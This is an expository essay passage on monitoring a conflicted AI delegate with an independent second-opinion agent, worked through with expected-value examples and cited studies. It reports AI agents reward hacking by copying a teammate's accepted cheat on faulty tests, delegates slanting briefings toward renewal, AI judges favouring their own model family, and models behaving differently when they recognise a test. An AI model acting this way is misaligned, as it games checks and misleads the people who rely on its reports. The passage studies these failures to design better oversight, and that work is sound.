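In the earlier example, renewing is worth +10 to Mara with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Suppose her delegate recommends renewal every time.

| What happens | Mara's average gain |
|---|---|
| She trusts the delegate and renews | −2 |
| Disclosure removes a sixth of its influence | About −1.7 |
| Disclosure leads her to ignore it and leave | 0 |
| The delegate is honest and she follows its advice | 6 |

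The second row uses a figure from the book experiment. Telling the AI to promote sponsored books raised their share by 34.4 points over neutral descriptions, and the labels reduced that increase by 5.7 points, or about a sixth. Renewing a coalition is a different decision from choosing a free e-book, so the figure is only a rough guide to how little a label might do.

Even if disclosure works perfectly, it raises her expected outcome from −2 to 0, a quarter of the way to 6. Knowing that the delegate always recommends renewal keeps her from being misled, but she still can't tell a good coalition from a bad one. She therefore leaves either kind, and in six cases out of ten she gives up a good coalition worth 10.

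A bare warning about the conflict can even cost Mara money because, like a ban on conflicted advice, it may deprive her of a delegate worth following. If she doesn't know about the conflict and follows a delegate that recommends renewal in half of bad cases, she gains 2 on average. Now suppose disclosure makes the delegate exaggerate, recommending renewal in 90% of bad cases, and makes Mara sceptical enough to follow it only half the time and leave the coalition otherwise. Her average gain falls to ½ × (6 − 8 × 0.9) = −0.6.

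Disclosing the measured lean would prevent some of these mistakes, because Mara could follow a delegate that leans slightly and ignore one that leans a lot. If the delegate always recommends renewal, its recommendation is worthless, and only facts about the coalition can raise her average gain above 0. Suppose the delegate has to reveal which comparisons it left out and what they showed, and these expose half of the bad coalitions without ever casting doubt on a good one. If Mara renews unless they expose a problem, she gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 on average. If they expose every bad coalition, she gains the full 6, but the delegate can only reveal comparisons that someone has made.

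## Second opinions from an independent agent

A second-opinion agent, an AI from outside the coalition, could examine the renewal for Mara and make the comparisons her delegate left out. Unlike the shared review that 10,000 households might pay for, it works for Mara alone, so it can weigh the coalition against what she wants. Nobody seems to have tested such an agent on a coalition renewal. The nearest evidence comes from human advisers, including surgeons, and from research on how often AI models repeat one another's mistakes.

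### From appointment to decision

A second opinion can go wrong before anyone writes it, for instance if the delegate picks the agent or summarises the records for it. The following procedure would avoid that:

1. When Mara joins the coalition, she picks the second agent and agrees a flat fee, which is the same whether she later renews or leaves. The coalition and the delegate's maker have no say.
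2. Four weeks before the renewal date, the agent starts work without waiting for her to ask.
3. It collects the raw records: her bank statements, the suppliers' invoices, the membership contract, and the delegate's log of orders and offers, including the offers it declined. Where possible, it gets them straight from the bank and the suppliers.
4. It asks outside shops what the same goods would cost.
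5. It files its report before seeing the delegate's briefing, and the delegate files the briefing before seeing the report. Neither can change what it has filed.
6. Each reads what the other filed and adds one short reply.
7. Mara gets both documents, with a list of the points on which they differ, and decides.

If she appoints the agent a year early, nobody yet knows which agent would give the most convenient answer. She also needs a right of access, because otherwise the third step depends on the goodwill of the coalition under review. Medicine has a partial model for this. Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* that German law gives patients the right to a second opinion before elective surgery and sets quality criteria for reimbursing it.

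In Mara's case, the third step should find the March offer, and the fourth should find the $4,500 she would have paid alone. The log might not contain the $4,500 figure, because the delegate may never have looked it up.

The fifth step keeps the briefing from influencing the agent. An agent that has just read "You paid $600 less than list price" might build its own report around list prices. Human second advisers also defer to the first for social reasons. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. An agent that hasn't seen the briefing can't soften its report to agree with it.

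The replies in the sixth step let the delegate supply facts that only it knows. For example, the cheapest outside shop may be one that Mara has refused to use since it lost a parcel.

### Four candidates

An agent from another maker gets no part of the $15 and has no partners in the coalition to protect. Its maker may still have a stake, since it might want to sell Mara its own delegate. The agent may also make the same mistakes as her current delegate.

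A copy of the delegate saved the day before it joined the coalition contains a record of Mara's tastes and has never dealt with the coalition's partners. After a merger, it might be the best remaining evidence that she had asked for quick delivery first. But the copy also has any bias that came from training. Giving the copy an outsider's role would help somewhat, because some models in the role-swap test judged quite differently when they had no connection to either system.

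The copy might also judge the briefing favourably because a model like itself wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to medical questions without being told which model wrote each one. Judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families placed the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that in a simple comparison, better answers can look like favouritism, but quality can't explain this gap because both groups of judges ranked the same answers. If the copy files its report before reading the briefing, this preference can affect only its reply.

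A rival coalition's agent would probably give Mara a second opinion for free, and it would certainly mention the March offer if its own coalition had made it. But it would also be biased toward getting her to leave her current coalition. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines when a decision maker benefits from consulting two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. In the opposed case, a longer debate with a chance to reply can bring out everything the experts know.

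People can trust advice that goes against the adviser's interest. Mara can believe the rival's agent if it tells her to stay in her coalition, and her own delegate if it tells her to leave. But an adviser that would recommend the same thing whatever the facts is no use to her, and adding a second that always recommends the opposite doesn't help. The rival is more useful for things Mara can check, such as a written offer with a price.

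Theorists don't entirely agree about opposed biases. In the model in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. She can also gain by committing to an "element of surprise". Mara might do something similar by having a more thorough check in randomly chosen years, so that the delegate can't tell which briefings will get one.

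The fourth candidate is a human adviser, whose mistakes may be less like a model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This suggests more variety among people, though it doesn't measure how closely a human's errors resemble a model's. A second model may add little to the first when the task is to forecast next year's prices. However, an accountant would charge far more than the $20 at issue and might also give the invoices to a chatbot.

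For most renewals, another maker's agent is probably the best choice, with the rival's written offer as one of the documents it reads.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second opinion from another company's model helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more likely to match when the same company had made both models. They were also more likely to match between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

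Mara couldn't solve this by consulting many agents and counting votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

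Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing the model family may achieve less than one would hope. Suppose that two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is then

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' internal judgements, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

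The formula applies to Mara's bad cases, the 40% in which the coalition won't serve her well. Her delegate wrongly recommends renewal in 75% of them. If a second agent misses 20% of the bad cases and its errors are independent of the delegate's, both fail in 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of them. If their errors overlap as much as possible, so that the delegate is wrong every time the second agent is, both fail in 20%. An agent that misses 60% would fail alongside the delegate in 45% of bad cases, even with independent errors. So Mara should look first for an agent good at spotting bad coalitions, and only then for one unlike her delegate.

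People can easily overestimate how well an independent agent reviews renewal advice, because the agent can catch every coalition that is plainly overcharging and still miss the ones that misled the delegate. A fair test would have to include close cases and comparisons that make a coalition look better than it is.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Mara could ask each agent whether the coalition cost less than buying alone, then ask in a separate conversation whether buying alone cost less than the coalition. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check can't catch the harder case, in which both agents consistently give the same wrong answer.

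Asking the agents for figures should also help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended questions that every model failed, but almost no such multiple-choice questions. The same difference appeared within one set of difficult science questions when the answer format changed. With only a few options, some model will presumably guess right. Two agents can likewise easily agree on "leave" by chance, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at $4,500 unless the figure is right or they share a source of error.

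### Keeping the agents apart

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, but could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

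Members' delegates might learn from each other in the same way. Suppose one delegate compares the coalition's prices with list prices and its principal renews. If the shared record marks that briefing as a success, other delegates may copy the comparison, and so may a second agent that reads the record. The second agent should therefore get invoices and offers but not past briefings, especially those marked as successes.

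Catching one bad briefing wouldn't stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer that Vaid added approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. So a second agent that finds a slanted comparison could do more good by warning the other members before they renew than by telling only Mara.

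There is also reason to start the second agent afresh each year. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

These were programming tasks with a test to pass, but a second agent has no such test unless someone grades it. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

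### How the first adviser reacts

The briefing may change if the delegate or its maker knows that Mara will get a second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied this with much the same dot-counting task as in their work on disclosure. Recipients saw only a small part of the grid and again earned money for estimates within ten dots of the truth. In the first three experiments, the main adviser knew the exact number and gained if the recipient's estimate was too high, while the second adviser gained only if it was accurate.

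| Experiment and condition | Main adviser's average error (dots too high) | Recipients within ten dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No second adviser | 120 | 29% |
| 1: Second adviser, main adviser unaware | 92 | 47% |
| 1: Second adviser, main adviser aware | 173 | 49% |
| 2: No second adviser | 112 | 22% |
| 2: Second adviser available for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| 2: Second adviser free and certain | 183 | 44% |
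| 3: Expert available for 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| 3: Expert available for $3 | 115 | 46% |
| 3: Poorly informed adviser for 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| 3: Poorly informed adviser for $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4: One round, no second adviser | 46 | 23% |
| 4: One round, second adviser | 70 | 47% |
| 4: Possible further rounds, no second adviser | 37 | 21% |
| 4: Possible further rounds, second adviser | 31 | 36% |

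In the first two experiments, the main advisers exaggerated more when they knew a second opinion was available, even if the recipient might choose not to buy it. They admitted caring more about their own payoff, and those who knew the recipient would get a free second opinion also considered exaggeration less unethical. The second adviser in these experiments could study the whole grid but didn't know the exact number, so couldn't prove the main adviser wrong.

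In the third experiment, the expert knew the exact number, while the poorly informed adviser saw the grid for only ten seconds. The main advisers exaggerated least when the expert cost 50 cents, presumably because they were likely to be exposed. In the fourth, neither adviser knew the exact number, and the main adviser could also earn $5 from an accurate estimate. The presence of a second adviser made the main adviser more biased if there was only one round, but not if the recipient might return for more rounds.

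Recipients were still usually better off with a second opinion. In the first, second and fourth experiments, their chance of being accurate rose by 15 to 23 percentage points, even where the main adviser had become more biased. Whether they gained money depended on the price. In the second experiment, people who paid $2 were right more than twice as often as those who declined, but earned no more overall. In the third, those who paid $3 for the poorly informed adviser ended up with an average of 50 cents, compared with $3.43 for those who kept their money.

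People who trusted the main adviser more were less likely to buy a second opinion, although their trust was unrelated to the quality of the advice. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the worst arrangement may be one where second opinions are available but nobody uses them, because the main adviser exaggerates and nothing corrects the exaggeration. Mara's second agent should therefore start work without waiting for her to ask.

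The paper also discusses keeping second opinions secret from the main adviser. Secrecy would remove the adviser's excuse to exaggerate, but also the fear of being exposed. When the adviser is an AI delegate, it seems better to tell it about a good second agent but not about a weak one.

As with disclosure, an AI delegate's maker could make its briefings more slanted by training it to win back lost renewals, even if the delegate feels neither shame nor entitlement. But if second agents regularly exposed slanted briefings and customers left as a result, the same kind of training would make the briefings more honest.

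### Second opinions before surgery

Surgery is a good test of second opinions outside the laboratory, because surgeons often earn money from the operations they recommend. Second doctors often disagree with the first. *Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries* followed 1,088 patients whose doctors had referred them for spine surgery. The second opinion programme recommended surgery for 34.7% of them. For spinal fusion, which the first doctors had recommended to 737 patients, the two opinions agreed in 3.7% of cases.

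*Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review, found that agreement on whether to operate ranged from 0% to 83% between studies. In one study, 44% of patients who got a second opinion had surgery within a year, compared with 75% of those who didn't. But these patients had sought the second opinion themselves, perhaps because they were already reluctant to have surgery. This is less of a concern with programmes run by insurers, but their results conflict. Surgery rates fell by 29% after one programme began and rose by 9% during another.

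Part of the benefit may come from doctors knowing that someone will check their advice. When Massachusetts required second opinions for some operations on Medicaid patients, around 1980, the number of operations fell by 20%. Health officials call this a sentinel effect. Voluntary programmes at the time attracted too few patients to save money. In *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany*, a gynaecologist says that expecting a patient to ask again would probably make a doctor reconsider the recommendation. This evidence fits the experiments with an expert second adviser and supports making the second opinion automatic.

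None of these figures shows which doctor was right. An insurer saves money when the second doctor advises against surgery, so there can be a financial interest behind the second opinion too. Another doctor in the German study said that when two opinions differ, "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right."

### What Mara does with two answers

In three experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that always showing people a second opinion made them less likely to follow an AI's bad advice, but also less likely to follow its good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could ask for a second opinion as needed, they sometimes followed less of the bad advice without following less of the good.

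Agreement has a different drawback. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI whose recommendation combined two assessments, one based on an image and one on a list of attributes. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make a recommendation more likely to be right. Yet when people could see that the assessments agreed, the share who overrode a wrong recommendation fell from 37.5% to 25%. Seeing the assessments disagree didn't make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

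To deal with both findings, the second agent could do its work every year but write to Mara at length only if its figures differ from the delegate's by more than an amount she has set, such as $15. Otherwise, she gets one line confirming that the check took place. In the longer message, the list of differences matters more than the two verdicts because she can check it. For example, she can check "Your delegate put the cost of buying alone at $4,700, using January prices. I got $4,500 from three shops this week", but not "Your delegate says renew and I say leave".

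More agents wouldn't necessarily help. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. People made better decisions with a small panel than with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. One dissenting adviser made people less inclined to follow the majority blindly, while wide disagreement confused them.

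### What a second agent is worth to Mara

In the running example, where renewing is worth +10 to Mara with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, a delegate that recommends renewal in 75% of bad cases leaves her with an average gain of 0. Suppose she now renews only if the delegate recommends it and the second agent doesn't object. If the delegate recommends renewal in a share q of bad cases, the second agent lets a share m of those recommendations through, and it wrongly objects in a share f of good cases, her average gain is

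6(1 − f) − 8qm

| Second agent | Delegate recommends renewal in 75% of bad cases | Delegate always recommends renewal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 (she ignores it and leaves) |
| Catches 80% of bad recommendations | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Catches 40% because of shared blind spots | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Catches 40%, with 10% false alarms | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The second column is probably the one to plan for. Without a second agent, the delegate can go no higher than 75% before Mara stops following it. With one, Mara does better following the filtered advice even if the delegate recommends renewal every time, so a delegate that pursues renewals has no reason to recommend fewer. The same reaction appeared in the dot-counting experiments, but here it requires no change of attitude, only a delegate that pursues renewals. A good second agent limits the damage to 0.4,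 while one that shares the delegate's blind spots lets it grow to 1.2.

False alarms lower the agent's value to Mara by 0.6 in every row, because she loses a coalition worth 10 in a tenth of the good cases. A higher false-alarm rate can cancel the benefit of the weaker agent, which catches 40% of bad recommendations. If the delegate always recommends renewal and the false-alarm rate reaches 20%, that agent is worth nothing to her.

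Even the best row falls short of the 6 she would get from an honest delegate, before she has paid for the second agent.

### Cost and the delegate's better knowledge

A check that costs more than the decision is worth is a bad purchase, as the poorly informed adviser was for those who paid $3. Mara has only $20 a year at stake, besides the repairs and the time she saves. But an AI can read 40 invoices cheaply, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* estimates that the cost of a given level of frontier capability fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026. Gathering outside quotes may cost more than reading the records, but members could share that expense. But if they all used the same agent, one blind spot would affect every renewal.

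A more serious objection is that the delegate knows Mara better. It has seen how she reacts to a late parcel, while a newcomer might recommend leaving to save $20 when she would happily pay $100 never to deal with a supplier again. The second agent can avoid guessing her preferences by recommending that she leave unless the free repairs and the time she saves are worth more than $20 a year to her, which she can judge herself. She could also write down her priorities when she joins, or let the saved copy of her delegate supply them.

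Knowing less about her even has an advantage, because the second agent can't fit a tilt to her as precisely as her delegate can.

### Privacy and checking the second agent

Mara's orders reveal when she is at home, what she eats and perhaps what illnesses she has, and using a second agent could let one more company see them. The suppliers may also want to keep their discounts confidential. The agent could run on Mara's device or on a server that releases only the finished report, and delete the records afterwards. It needs her orders but not the other members' names. A rival coalition's agent should get only a list of goods to price, because the full records would show it the exact prices it had to beat.

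A consumer group could test second agents on cases with known answers. It could invent a thousand membership years, some good and some bad, mix them with real ones, and publish how many bad coalitions each agent caught and how many good ones it rejected. Because the testers wrote the cases, they would know the right answers and wouldn't need a third agent to check the second, a fourth to check the third, and so on. The invented years would need to look real, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The group could also have people audit a small random sample of real reports.

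The second agent also comes up for renewal, because Mara pays its fee every year. If it never objects, it looks like a waste of money, so it has a reason to find fault with a good coalition. She should therefore judge it on its published false alarms as well as the real problems it finds, and have someone else remind her about its fee.
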